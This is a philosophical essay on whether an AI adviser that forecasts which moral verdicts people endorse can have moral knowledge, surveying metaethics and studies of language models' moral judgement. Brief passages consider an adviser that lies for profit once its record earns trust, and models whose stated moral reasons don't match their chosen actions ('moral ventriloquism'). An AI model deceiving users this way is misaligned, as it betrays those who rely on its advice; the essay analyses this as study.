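Harman could reply that Sturgeon has changed too much, and that we should keep the children's act as it was and imagine only that it wasn't wrong. The passer-by would then have condemned it anyway. Sturgeon grants this but points out that physics fails the same test. If the physicist's theory were so mistaken that vapor trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have thought she saw a proton.

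Whether a particular person's judgement passes Sturgeon's own version of the test is an empirical question. Someone who hates children and assumes that any child having fun is up to no good would fail it, because they would condemn the children whatever they did to the cat. We could test the panel in a similar way by giving one group the case of the doctor who hides a diagnosis and another group a case in which he reveals it. If both groups condemned him, we would suspect that they just disliked doctors. If only the first did, we would know that concealment affects their votes, but we would need moral judgement to say that concealment makes the doctor's conduct wrong.

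Critics of Sturgeon say that non-moral facts fully explain our moral beliefs. In an example from other lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Alice keeps her word and Charles comes to believe that she is good. Her keeping her word already explains his belief, so her goodness seems to have nothing left to explain. According to Cline, Sturgeon thinks this reasoning would rule out far too much, because we could equally say that a person's brain chemistry leaves her beliefs and desires with nothing to explain.

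Cline has a narrower objection. The most convincing moral explanations, such as the claim that racial oppression caused protest in apartheid South Africa, use words like "oppressive", which seem to both describe and condemn. But if the condemnation isn't part of what the word means, as the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen argues, then the explanation is an ordinary descriptive one. Unless Sturgeon's allies are willing to reduce moral facts to descriptive ones, they must rely on explanations that use bare words like "good" and "right", such as "The panel endorsed the verdict because it was right". Cline thinks these are the least plausible. "The panel condemned the doctor because he was cruel" sounds more plausible, mainly because we can picture what he did.

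Harman allows that we could have evidence for moral facts if they consist of other facts. We can learn about the average American citizen, whom nobody has met, by studying actual Americans, because we can define facts about him in terms of facts about them. Moral facts may likewise consist of facts about people's interests and needs. Harman thinks such an account would be complex and vague, though Cline notes that he goes on to defend one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if some natural facts are also moral facts, it is up to the critic to show that they explain nothing.

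The principle that evidence supports only what helps explain it may also be too strict. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm that hasn't arrived yet and so can't explain the reading. Low air pressure explains both. Similarly, patients' distress might explain why the panel condemned the doctor and also be what made his conduct wrong. The vote would then be evidence that his conduct was wrong, even if its wrongness explained nothing.

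Horn discusses a comparable idea about evolution, that natural selection favoured moral judgements that are mostly true, though not because they are true. He argues that realists can't establish this without relying on moral beliefs that the influence of evolution has already put in doubt. A listener who treats the panel's vote like a barometer reading also has to rely on a moral belief, that causing patients distress is bad. That assumption seems modest, but harder verdicts would require more controversial ones.

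However, the sceptic about the adviser can accept Sturgeon's view. Even if the panel condemned the doctor because he acted wrongly, which would count in the panel's favour, the modeller only has to know how panel members react to concealment. Someone could similarly learn to predict what physicists will report without knowing what a proton is. If Harman is right and no reduction of moral facts is available, the panel's votes are no evidence of what is right, and the listener loses her main reason for caring how it would vote. Their dispute therefore matters a good deal for whether she should consult the adviser, but very little for whether the adviser has moral knowledge.

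### An anthropologist, a swindler and a forecaster of 1920

An anthropologist who has spent two years in a village where people expect a widow to marry her late husband's brother might correctly predict, nineteen times in twenty, which refusals the elders will excuse and which they will condemn. She might also think the custom is unjust. If she writes in her notebook that it would be wrong for a certain widow to refuse, she means only that the villagers consider it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recognizes this use of the word.

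Her record supports the sceptic's claim that a model of people can be enough to predict what they will endorse, since she predicts this accurately without accepting their verdicts. But it would be odd to infer that she has no moral knowledge, because if the custom really is unjust, she knows a moral fact that the elders don't.

A swindler telephones widows and tells them that their husbands died owing him money. He can tell who will feel bound to pay, who will want to ask a son first and who will think it wrong to pay without seeing a receipt. He would be very good at predicting which verdicts about debts people endorse. He may also know that he is doing wrong and not care. Some philosophers deny that this is possible, because they think nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it. In their view, the swindler knows only what other people call wrong. His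 predictions would be the same whether or not these philosophers are right.

Unlike the anthropologist, the swindler has a motive to lie. He could register nineteen or twenty verdicts that he expects decent people to endorse, let the notary confirm his success, and then announce that everyone has a duty to invest in his company. A prospective record doesn't show that the adviser believes its own verdicts, or that it will be honest when it could make money by lying.

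A forecaster can also correctly predict a panel's moral mistakes. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilize people in its institutions without their consent if officials had classed them as "feeble-minded". Many educated Americans supported such laws. Suppose a forecaster in 1920 had made a sealed prediction that well-read people would endorse compulsory sterilization after studying the leading books on heredity and discussing the matter at length. If the prediction had come true, almost nobody today would take his success as evidence that compulsory sterilization was right.

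A defender of the access hypothesis can answer that this endorsement wasn't informed. Supporters of sterilization falsely believed that parents passed on low intelligence, poverty and criminality to their children by simple inheritance. If they had known the facts, many might have changed their minds. This answer does explain why educated support was a poor guide to what was right in this case, but it also suggests that the forecaster succeeded partly because he knew which false beliefs his readers held. Someone who understood heredity better, and assumed that the readers did too, would have made a worse forecast.

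The readers of 1920 also thought they had the facts, which they had got from respected scientists. Anyone preparing a panel's reading list then would probably have chosen the same books. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* argues that people who claim moral knowledge when many others have believed the opposite must explain how those others went wrong, and the explanation must not apply equally to themselves. One dissenter in a thousand is no great worry, since any method produces occasional mistakes. But if thousands of people use the same method and reach the opposite conclusion, we can no longer defend ours just by citing the method.

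In the case of sterilization, the defender can meet this demand because we know more about genetics than people did in 1920. But she also needs a reason to think that the verdicts today's panel endorsed don't rest on a comparable mistake, and the adviser's score can't provide that reason.

False beliefs about heredity may not account for all of the support either. Someone could have understood genetics and still thought that the state may sterilize people to save public money. That is a bad moral view, and learning more biology wouldn't have changed it. A defender might still say that this person would have changed his mind under ideal conditions of information and reasoning, but that is no longer a claim about how any actual panel voted.

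### Verdicts that the adviser expects people to reject

An adviser in 1920 who knew that compulsory sterilization was wrong, and expected informed readers to agree, would have lost a point when they disagreed. If panels are right 80 percent of the time, they should reject the correct verdict on about four questions in twenty, so an adviser that is right about all twenty will have only about sixteen verdicts endorsed. An adviser that predicts the panel with 95 percent accuracy, and always asserts what it expects the panel to endorse, will have about nineteen endorsed, although only 77 percent of its verdicts will be right (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). Ranking these advisers by endorsement therefore favours the one that is wrong more often. Peter Singer made an early version of this complaint against judging moral theories by how well they fit people's considered opinions.

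Scoring the forecasts separately removes the penalty, because an adviser can then earn a point for predicting that the panel will reject its verdict, as the dissenter did. These dissenting verdicts are the informative ones, because an adviser that only repeats what it expects people to endorse never gives any.

The sealed envelope contained no dissenting verdicts, since the adviser forecast that the panel would endorse all twenty. That would be slightly suspicious if somebody else had picked the questions, because an adviser with moral knowledge and a good understanding of the panel should have expected to lose about four of the votes. But this adviser picked its own questions, so it may have avoided those on which it held unpopular opinions.

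Dissent alone isn't a sign of insight. An adviser that contradicted the panel on four questions chosen at random would get 13.6 of the twenty right on average, fewer than the sixteen it would get right by always agreeing. So we still need a way other than the vote to tell whether a dissenting verdict is correct.

The adviser could make this easier by writing down why it expects the panel to go wrong. In 1920, for example, it might have written that compulsory sterilization was wrong and that readers would endorse it because they misunderstood heredity. Later genetics would have confirmed the point about heredity, and anyone who had supported sterilization for that reason would have had to reconsider. But a geneticist with no special moral insight could have spotted the same mistake. The confirmation would be a reason to take the adviser's verdict more seriously, but it would not show that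 the adviser was a good judge of right and wrong.

People who test language models for moral competence face much the same difficulty. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, complain that existing tests mainly check whether models match human judgements. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that thirteen models overwhelmingly justified their answers in the language of the most advanced stages of moral development, regardless of their size or how they were prompted. Some also chose actions that didn't fit their stated reasons. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that training taught the models to sound morally mature, though it notes that its evidence is only correlational.

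It proposes testing models on pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the correct action. These dilemmas would serve the same purpose as dissenting verdicts, because a model that only reproduces admired language should get them wrong. But the people who write the dilemmas must first decide which action is correct, and they could be mistaken too.

Another approach is to examine an adviser's reasons as well as its verdicts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a test by Kilov and colleagues that scores how well a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them and combines them into a judgement, with an ethicist's performance as the baseline. Unlike a count of votes, such a test can detect an adviser that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason. But the ethicist now sets the standard, as the panel did before,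 so a program could still score well by being good at modelling ethicists.

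## What existing records of predicted moral judgement show

The adviser with the sealed list is imaginary, but people cite the records of real people and programs as evidence of moral foresight or moral skill. To compare a real record with the adviser's, we need to know what the person or program predicted, whose judgement decided whether the prediction was correct, and whether the prediction came before that judgement. We also need to know whether someone could have done as well just by modelling other people's opinions.

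### Bentham and hindsight

Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, which was then punishable by death in England. He looked for anyone the act harmed, but the men were willing, and he found no good evidence that it weakened them, reduced the population or left women worse off. Bentham feared what people would think of him if he published the essay. It first appeared in full in 1978, eleven years after Parliament legalized private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales.

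Utilitarians, who think we should do whatever produces the most well-being, often cite the essay as an example of moral foresight. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, aims for this kind of foresight in "Future-proof ethics" (2022). Many of our ancestors' moral intuitions look terrible to us, so some of ours will probably look terrible later. Karnofsky wants to act in ways that will still look good after further moral progress. He hopes that a few systematic principles, such as giving weight to the interests of every being that can suffer, will be a better guide than intuition.

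Bentham's essay is in one respect more impressive than the sealed list, because someone who wanted only to say what educated people in 1785 would accept would never have written it. But Bentham didn't forecast that later generations would agree with him, let alone when. The agreement that now counts in his favour is ours, and we chose him as an example because we agree with him.

Bentham also held opinions that we don't now share. In the 1790s he designed a private company that would have rounded up beggars, put young children to work and run about 250 workhouses holding some 2,000 people each. His admirers rarely mention this plan when they praise his foresight. If we count only the opinions we now share, anyone who ever held an unpopular opinion that later caught on has a perfect record.

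We also choose which reformers to remember. Imagine a thousand of them, each with ten unpopular opinions, and suppose that every opinion independently has a 10 percent chance of winning general acceptance two centuries later, whatever its merits. The average reformer will have one success. A particular reformer's chance of having five or more is only about 0.16 percent, but the chance that at least one of the thousand will do so is:

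1 − (1 − 0.0016)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

Historians would probably call that person far ahead of their time.

Registering forecasts in advance solves this problem, because the failures stay on the list with the successes. It also forces the forecaster to state the exact verdict, the people who will judge it and the date. For example, Bentham argued that the law should leave these men alone, and without those details it isn't obvious whether the later acceptance of same-sex marriage should count as a further success for him.

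Registration wouldn't help Karnofsky much in the short run, since nobody can check a forecast about the moral views of 2126 until then. Later generations might also approve of our conduct for bad reasons. For example, a dictator who controlled the schools for long enough could make his own ethics look good in hindsight.

### The first machine predictors

Programs are easier to test than reformers because we can give them hundreds of cases and count every answer. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early example, MedEthEx, a program meant to advise doctors. A medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties were at stake, including respect for the patient's autonomy, and then said which response was right. The program looked for a rule that fit all her answers and used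 it to predict what she would advise in new cases.

MedEthEx could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it relied on one ethicist's judgement. Accurate predictions would show that it had modelled that ethicist well, but whether a doctor should follow them would depend on how good the ethicist was.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, studied something closer to predicting what people think after reflection. A careful judgement may take somebody hours, so the team wanted to predict careful judgements from many quick ones. They built a web app and collected 25,174 judgements from more than 800 people, who had different amounts of time to answer.

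Some questions required rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others were about whether a politician's statement was true. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the report, people answered both kinds better when they had more time. The team tried several prediction methods, including one used to recommend films, which predicts a person's answer from the answers of people who have agreed with them before.

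Ought, a research organization that took part, said the larger goal was to "predict human preferences after deliberation". But none of these questions was moral, which made it easier to tell whether thinking for longer brought people nearer the truth. Anyone can look up that a blue whale can weigh well over 100,000 kilograms, but if people change their minds about euthanasia after a month's thought, we can't look up whether their new view is better.

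The project's results were disappointing even on these simpler questions. The report warned that its dataset had serious limitations, and Evans and colleagues joked in a set of slides that they had shown how to spend a million dollars and "get no conference paper out of it". Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* lists the app as discontinued.

Delphi, a system the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, predicted moral verdicts. Users could type in an act, such as ignoring a phone call from a friend, and get back a short judgement. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations, mostly from paid online workers. People who checked the first version's answers accepted up to 92.1 percent of them, compared with 52.3 percent for GPT-3, a general language model with no special training for the task.

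The developers tested Delphi on situations it hadn't seen in training, as is usual in machine learning, so a program that had only memorized its training examples would have failed. But the people who checked the answers gave their first reactions, so the test measured immediate endorsement. Delphi's good results are also easy to explain, since its developers had trained it to reproduce the judgements of people like these.

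Users soon found that Delphi labelled genocide acceptable if it made everybody happy. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) say in *Discerning What Matters* that Delphi models common moral intuitions well but lacks the deeper competence that moral reasoning needs. They also cite Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022), who found that language models could beat humans on ethics datasets while making basic moral mistakes that humans rarely make. Albrecht and his co-authors could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing anything morally important. Such a model isn't very good at predicting people's judgements either, since most people would give the same answer to both versions.

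### High correlations and known answers

Newer language models can give plausible moral verdicts without Delphi's special training, but they can agree with people less than they seem to. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' predictions with 940 people's ratings of 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the average human ratings, as in the earlier study of GPT-3.5, but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

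A correlation can hide this kind of exaggeration. If people rate three acts 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale and a model predicts 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect although two of the three predictions are wrong. The sealed list would hide it too, because an adviser who only has to forecast whether a panel will accept a verdict can exaggerate how strongly people feel and still get every forecast right.

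*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models' answers with those people gave in the Moral Machine, a huge online survey of dilemmas about driverless cars, such as whether to spare pedestrians or passengers. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the study covered 52 models and again found that models exaggerated human preferences. On a measure where 0 means indifference, GPT-4 had preferences above 0.9 where people's were about 0.6.

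The Moral Machine's results had been public since 2018, so this study tests how well the models fit opinions that were already published. A model might have learned from articles about the survey that most people would spare the young before the old. Even a much closer fit wouldn't be a record of predictions made before the results were known.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used the same survey to build a model that predicts people's choices in these dilemmas and is simple enough to explain those choices. They point out that predicting behaviour better doesn't always mean understanding it better. Their model is meant only to describe how people decide, so its accuracy gives a car maker no reason to think that people decide well.

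### When laypeople grade moral advice

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent comparison between a model and a moral expert. It reports people's ratings of moral writing and contains no forecasts. In the first study, people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than explanations by other people.

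The second study used 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated Appiah's advice and GPT-4o's. They found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced.

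The word "perceived" in the study's title matters because a reader might rate a reply highly for being kind and clear without accepting its verdict about what to do. Even readers who accepted the verdict were giving a first impression, and they faced the same credentials problem as anyone choosing between moral advisers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such investigations need to be taken with a grain of salt, given how hard the column's questions are.

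The result also seems to depend on who does the rating. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) asked online participants, MBA students and a panel of experts that included academics and clergy to compare Appiah's advice with that of the older GPT-4. When they had to choose, the online participants picked the model's advice about 60 percent of the time, while the students and experts had no significant preference.

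Style may explain some of the models' success. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and preferred GPT-4's to those written by people. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to GPT-4's writing style. It also reports that the study used only ten pairs of texts and that the human writers were undergraduates.

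Professional columnists generally write better than undergraduates, so poor human writing is a less likely explanation of Dillion's second result. Readers might still prefer a chatbot's patient, orderly style to a columnist's. Researchers could test this by having the model rewrite the columnist's advice in its own style and checking whether the difference in ratings disappears.

### Noticing what matters

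Kilov and colleagues designed the test mentioned earlier, which scores not just the verdict but separate tasks in moral reasoning, such as identifying the relevant features of a case. They gave twelve cases to six language models and 22 laypeople, and asked them what further information would help. Another 590 laypeople then compared the responses in pairs and decided which did each task better.

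The team turned these choices into scores. If one respondent's score is a and another's is b, the chance that a judge prefers the first is:

Pr(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the laypeople on identifying the relevant features, which means judges would prefer its response to a layperson's about 58 percent of the time. None of the six models did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task.

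But these cases came from published research, so they may have been in the models' training data. They also contained little irrelevant detail. If a two-sentence case mentions that a man is ill, his illness probably matters, and the researcher who wrote the case has already largely singled it out. For a second experiment, the team took unpublished stories about everyday life, removed morally loaded language and left the important features among irrelevant details.

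Here three of the models were significantly worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered. The lowest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.35 below them, which means judges would prefer its response to a layperson's about 41 percent of the time. GPT-4o and the other two models did about as well as the laypeople, so GPT-4o no longer had its earlier advantage.

The imaginary adviser forecast votes on verdicts that somebody had already put into words, such as that a doctor may not hide a diagnosis. A person who needs advice often starts with a muddled story about, say, a sick mother, an angry brother and a house, and doesn't know which part of it raises the moral problem. The adviser's forecasting record is little evidence of whether it would identify that part.

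The experiments have limitations. The researchers picked the best human response to each case from several, which made the laypeople look better than a typical layperson would. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and the judges didn't rate them significantly above the laypeople on any task. Perhaps the philosophers were no better, or perhaps the lay judges couldn't tell, in which case their ratings of the models are also less informative.

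Lazar, who worked on those experiments, has since argued that researchers are underestimating the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines a test from *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain. When models wrote free-form analyses, even the best met only about 60 to 75 percent of the checklist.

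Zhu and Lazar think this comparison is unfair, because nobody puts every relevant consideration into one answer. So they gave the models the philosophers' own task of writing a checklist, and measured how much of the philosophers' checklist it covered. They did this for 100 dilemmas, with results that included the following:

| Model | Score of its free-form analysis | Coverage by the model's own checklist |
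|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the test's own instructions allowed. After two language models rewrote these criteria in more general terms, the average score for free-form analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

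These results are strong evidence that the models can identify which considerations philosophers think relevant. But the last row of the table is a little worrying, because Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model. If its checklist covers almost as much as those of the best models, then either such considerations are easy to list or the measure is too lenient. More general criteria are also easier to satisfy. GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, proposed the rewritten criteria, and another language model did the scoring.

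Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' checklists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers', even though the selection of cases favoured the philosophers. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models on consequences, harms and benefits, 917 to 878.

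The main lesson of this work for the dispute between the modelling and access hypotheses is that moral reasoning can be modelled as well as verdicts. A program that predicts which reasons philosophers will list has learned something about how they think. It may still be only modelling them, and Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

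*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, and its figures complicate the modelling hypothesis in a different way. It uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Language models sorted more than 600 model-written answers to six moral dilemmas into these stages. The two highest stages accounted for 86 percent of the answers, compared with roughly 20 percent for human adults. About half of adults reason at Stage 4, where rules and social order matter most, but only 10 percent of the answers fell into that stage.

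So the models didn't write like typical adults. If they were imitating anyone, it was presumably the kind of person whose moral language their trainers admired. An adviser that treated everyone as reasoning this way might be bad at predicting how an ordinary panel would vote. But a model can express its own opinion differently from most people and still predict accurately what they will say, much as a judge can know what the public thinks of a sentence.

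A high stage of moral reasoning doesn't show that an answer is correct. In one of the dilemmas, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife, and someone can appeal to universal principles to defend either choice. No humans checked how the judge models classified the answers, so the models may also have placed some answers at too high a stage because of their elevated language.

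In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. They identify several obstacles to evaluating competence. A model can imitate moral reasoning without doing any. What someone should do in a particular case depends on many considerations, not all of them moral. People around the world also hold different moral views.

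A team that includes a researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham recommends combining tests designed to confirm a model's competence with tests designed to expose a lack of it. According to the university, the team thinks proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) similarly argue for examining how models reason, because a model that reaches correct answers for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new situations.

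We could therefore test the imaginary adviser by changing one detail that ought to matter morally but that panels tend to overlook, and another that panels react to but that ought not to matter, to see which changes the adviser's own verdict. We would learn more from this than from another twenty successful forecasts. As before, though, someone would first have to decide which details ought to matter.

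### The study nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to have registered forecasts of which moral verdicts people would endorse after informed reflection, then scored those forecasts once people had reflected. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations of language models and found that all but one scored verdicts, 52 compared verdicts with a reference standard such as crowd or expert judgements, and 66 used fixed sets of test cases. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it didn't match the standard. The survey wasn't designed to find registered forecasts, so it can't rule them out, but it does show that the usual methods are far from registering forecasts and scoring them later.

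Research on public deliberation comes close to supplying the panel. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy (2025)* draws on a large experiment in which citizens held organized discussions of political issues, and examines whether their considered judgements affected their votes a year later. The organizers of such an experiment already record what people think after hearing arguments and talking to one another. They would only have to ask some advisers for forecasts beforehand and include more moral questions.

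The Habermas Machine is close to a real version of the imaginary adviser. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes this system, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built in 2024 to find common ground between people who disagree. It drafts group statements from the participants' opinions, predicts which ones they will prefer, and revises the statement in response to their criticisms. It makes its predictions before people vote, but it uses them to write something the participants will like. The imaginary adviser had to give its verdicts a year in advance and couldn't adjust them to suit the panel.

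The missing study would also need to compare the adviser with a baseline that always predicts no change. Suppose a panel votes on 200 moral verdicts before and after a year of reflection, and its majority changes sides on 20 of them. The baseline would be right on 180 verdicts, or 90 percent, without using any information about how reflection affects people. An adviser that correctly predicted half of the changes, and wrongly predicted four others, would be right on 186, or 93 percent. The two scores are close, but only the adviser has shown any ability to tell which verdicts will survive reflection.

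## The reply from idealized endorsement

An adviser that beat the no-change baseline in such a study would have shown real skill at predicting people. The sceptic takes this to be different from knowing what is right. Many philosophers think the two are connected, because in their view what is right depends on what people would endorse if they knew enough and reasoned well enough. Someone who agrees can defend the adviser like this:

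1. A verdict is right if and only if suitably idealized people would endorse it.
2. The adviser reliably predicts what suitably idealized people would endorse.
3. So the adviser reliably predicts which verdicts are right.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The defender can accept everything the sceptic says about how the forecasts work and reply that the adviser can know which verdicts are right just by having a good enough model of the right people.

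She has good reason not to say this about people as they are. Richard Chappell's *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) considers the view that an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. Nobody could then be mistaken about what is wrong for them, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives similar examples about a person's own good. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it although he would love it. Their present desires are a poor guide to what would be good for them, much as educated support for compulsory sterilization in 1920 was a poor guide to whether it was right.

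### What the theories idealize

Roderick Firth published the best-known early theory of this kind in 1952. He holds that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake and no special attachment to anyone involved, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. To judge the doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis, the observer would have to know what the patient feared, what the family hoped for and what it is like to find out too late. Firth leaves out moral facts because an observer who approved of acts for being right couldn't help explain what rightness is. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) places ideal observer theories in the same broad family as divine command theories, since both characterize morality by how certain individuals react.

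Peter Railton (1986) defines a person's good as what they would want for their actual self if they knew all about their own condition. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk, which would make him feel worse. With that knowledge, Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for him. Railton then counts an act as right, roughly, if it would be the rational choice from a standpoint that gives equal weight to everyone's good, defined in this way.

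David Lewis (1989), writing about value rather than rightness, held that something is valuable if we would want to want it once we had imagined it fully. As Sobel notes, this requires perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Michael Smith (1994) requires more. He asks what we would want if we were fully rational, with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that fit together after careful deliberation. He expects fully rational people to agree about what to do in a given situation, and accepts that if they wouldn't, there would be no moral facts.

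Sharon Street ties normative truth to the practical point of view and doesn't expect such agreement. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), she argues that this point of view, not a procedure, defines constructivism. On her view, a judgement about what a particular person ought to do is true if it survives scrutiny in light of that person's other values and the non-moral facts.

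The adviser would have to forecast very different things under these theories. Under Firth's, it would predict the reaction of someone far better informed than anyone it could learn from, and under Smith's, it would predict the conclusion that all fully rational people would share. There may be no shared conclusion under Street's theory, so the adviser might have to forecast each panel member's conclusion separately.

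### Making a verdict right and recognizing that it is right

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can ask the same about idealized people. If we read the defender's first premise constitutively, their endorsement makes a verdict right. If we read it evidentially, the verdict is right anyway, and idealized people endorse it because they are in a good position to see that it is. Only the evidential reading is open to a moral realist in the strong sense used here. (Railton calls himself a realist, but he ties what is right to what people would want.)

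Crispin Wright (1992) draws the same contrast by comparing judgements that determine a truth with judgements that detect one. On a common view of colour, for a tomato to be red just is for it to look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight, so their judgement determines its colour. But people detect that a table is square by measuring it, and their judgement doesn't make it square. Wright argues that judgements made under the best conditions determine a truth only if we can say what those conditions are without relying on the truths in question. We can do that for colour, because we can describe daylight and normal eyesight without first deciding which things are red. Wright doubted that we can do it for morality. If we say that a good judge must be fair, or must take cruelty seriously, we have used our own moral judgement to choose the judge. Firth tries to avoid this by describing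 his observer only in psychological terms, but someone still has to explain why those traits are the ones that matter.

On the constitutive reading, idealized people can't be wrong, because there are no moral facts independent of what they would endorse. On the evidential reading they could be wrong, so the realist needs an argument that they would get things right. The usual argument appeals to convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that moral disagreements persist because there are no moral facts to settle them. A realist can make the reverse argument that when well-informed people from different backgrounds come to agree, the best explanation is that they have recognized something true.

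Moral agreement that supports this argument is harder to find than moral agreement in general. The encyclopedia's example of agreement is Peter Singer's case of a toddler drowning in a shallow pond. People in all cultures agree that a passer-by should wade in, even if it ruins a new suit. But they agree immediately, and common human sympathy would explain that as well as moral insight would. We'd have better evidence if people who started on opposite sides moved towards one answer as they learned more, and if that answer wasn't simply the one that suited them.

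Even then, the realist would have to explain why some people didn't change their views. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* considers the popular explanation that religion and class interest distorted the moral views of earlier societies. Both forces were powerful, but modern belief in equality also owes much to the religious idea that all souls are equal before God. On one historical account, liberal equality also served the interests of the lower and middle classes, who feared authoritarian terror. So if eleven members of the panel agree, they can't explain the twelfth member's dissent simply by blaming her upbringing, because their upbringings shaped their views too.

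### From the panel's vote to an ideal one

Even if idealized endorsement and rightness coincide, the defender still has to extrapolate from the votes of actual people to those of idealized ones, and the notary can never score that extrapolation.

Let k be the number of the twenty verdicts on which idealized people would disagree with the panel. The adviser's forecasts matched the panel's votes on all but one. If that one is among the k, then the adviser disagrees with idealized people on k − 1 verdicts, and otherwise on k + 1. So if ideal conditions would overturn two of the panel's votes, the adviser is wrong about one verdict or three, and if they would overturn eight, it is wrong about seven or nine. For a longer list, write d(X, Y) for the share of verdicts on which X and Y differ, F for the forecasts, E for the panel's votes and I for the votes of idealized people. Then:

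|d(E, I) − d(F, E)| ≤ d(F, I) ≤ d(E, I) + d(F, E)

The record measures only d(F, E), which is 5 percent here. The defender needs to know d(F, I), which lies within five percentage points of d(E, I), but the record doesn't measure d(E, I) either. Even a perfect score wouldn't help, because it would mean only that the adviser was wrong exactly as often as the panel.

We do sometimes have good reason to believe things about conditions that nobody can produce. A ball rolls further on a polished floor than on a carpet, and further still on ice, and physicists infer that it would never stop if there were no friction or air resistance. The panel's organizers could try something similar by holding votes in the first week and again after three, six and twelve months. They might find that the adviser's list matches twelve of the panel's verdicts at first, then fifteen, seventeen and nineteen. The panel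 would be moving towards the adviser's verdicts as it learned more, which is what we'd expect if the adviser had predicted where reflection leads. An adviser that had only studied people's first reactions would match the panel best in the first week and less well after that.

But physicists can measure friction and know when it is close to zero, whereas nobody can say how close a year of reading brings the panel to full information. A fact the panel hasn't yet learned could reverse a vote that had been stable for months. The trend might also reflect a biased reading list, or members conforming to one another's views after a year of meetings.

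The organizers could deal with some of these problems. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, Sobel says, we would make sure she was equally hungry for each, cleanse her palate in between, and change the order so that leftover toothpaste didn't ruin whichever came first. Organizers could likewise run several panels that never meet, present the arguments to them in different orders, and have rival groups choose the reading. If every panel reached the same conclusion, and the adviser had predicted it, the extrapolation would be much more convincing. If the order of the arguments made a big difference, reflection might not lead to any single conclusion.

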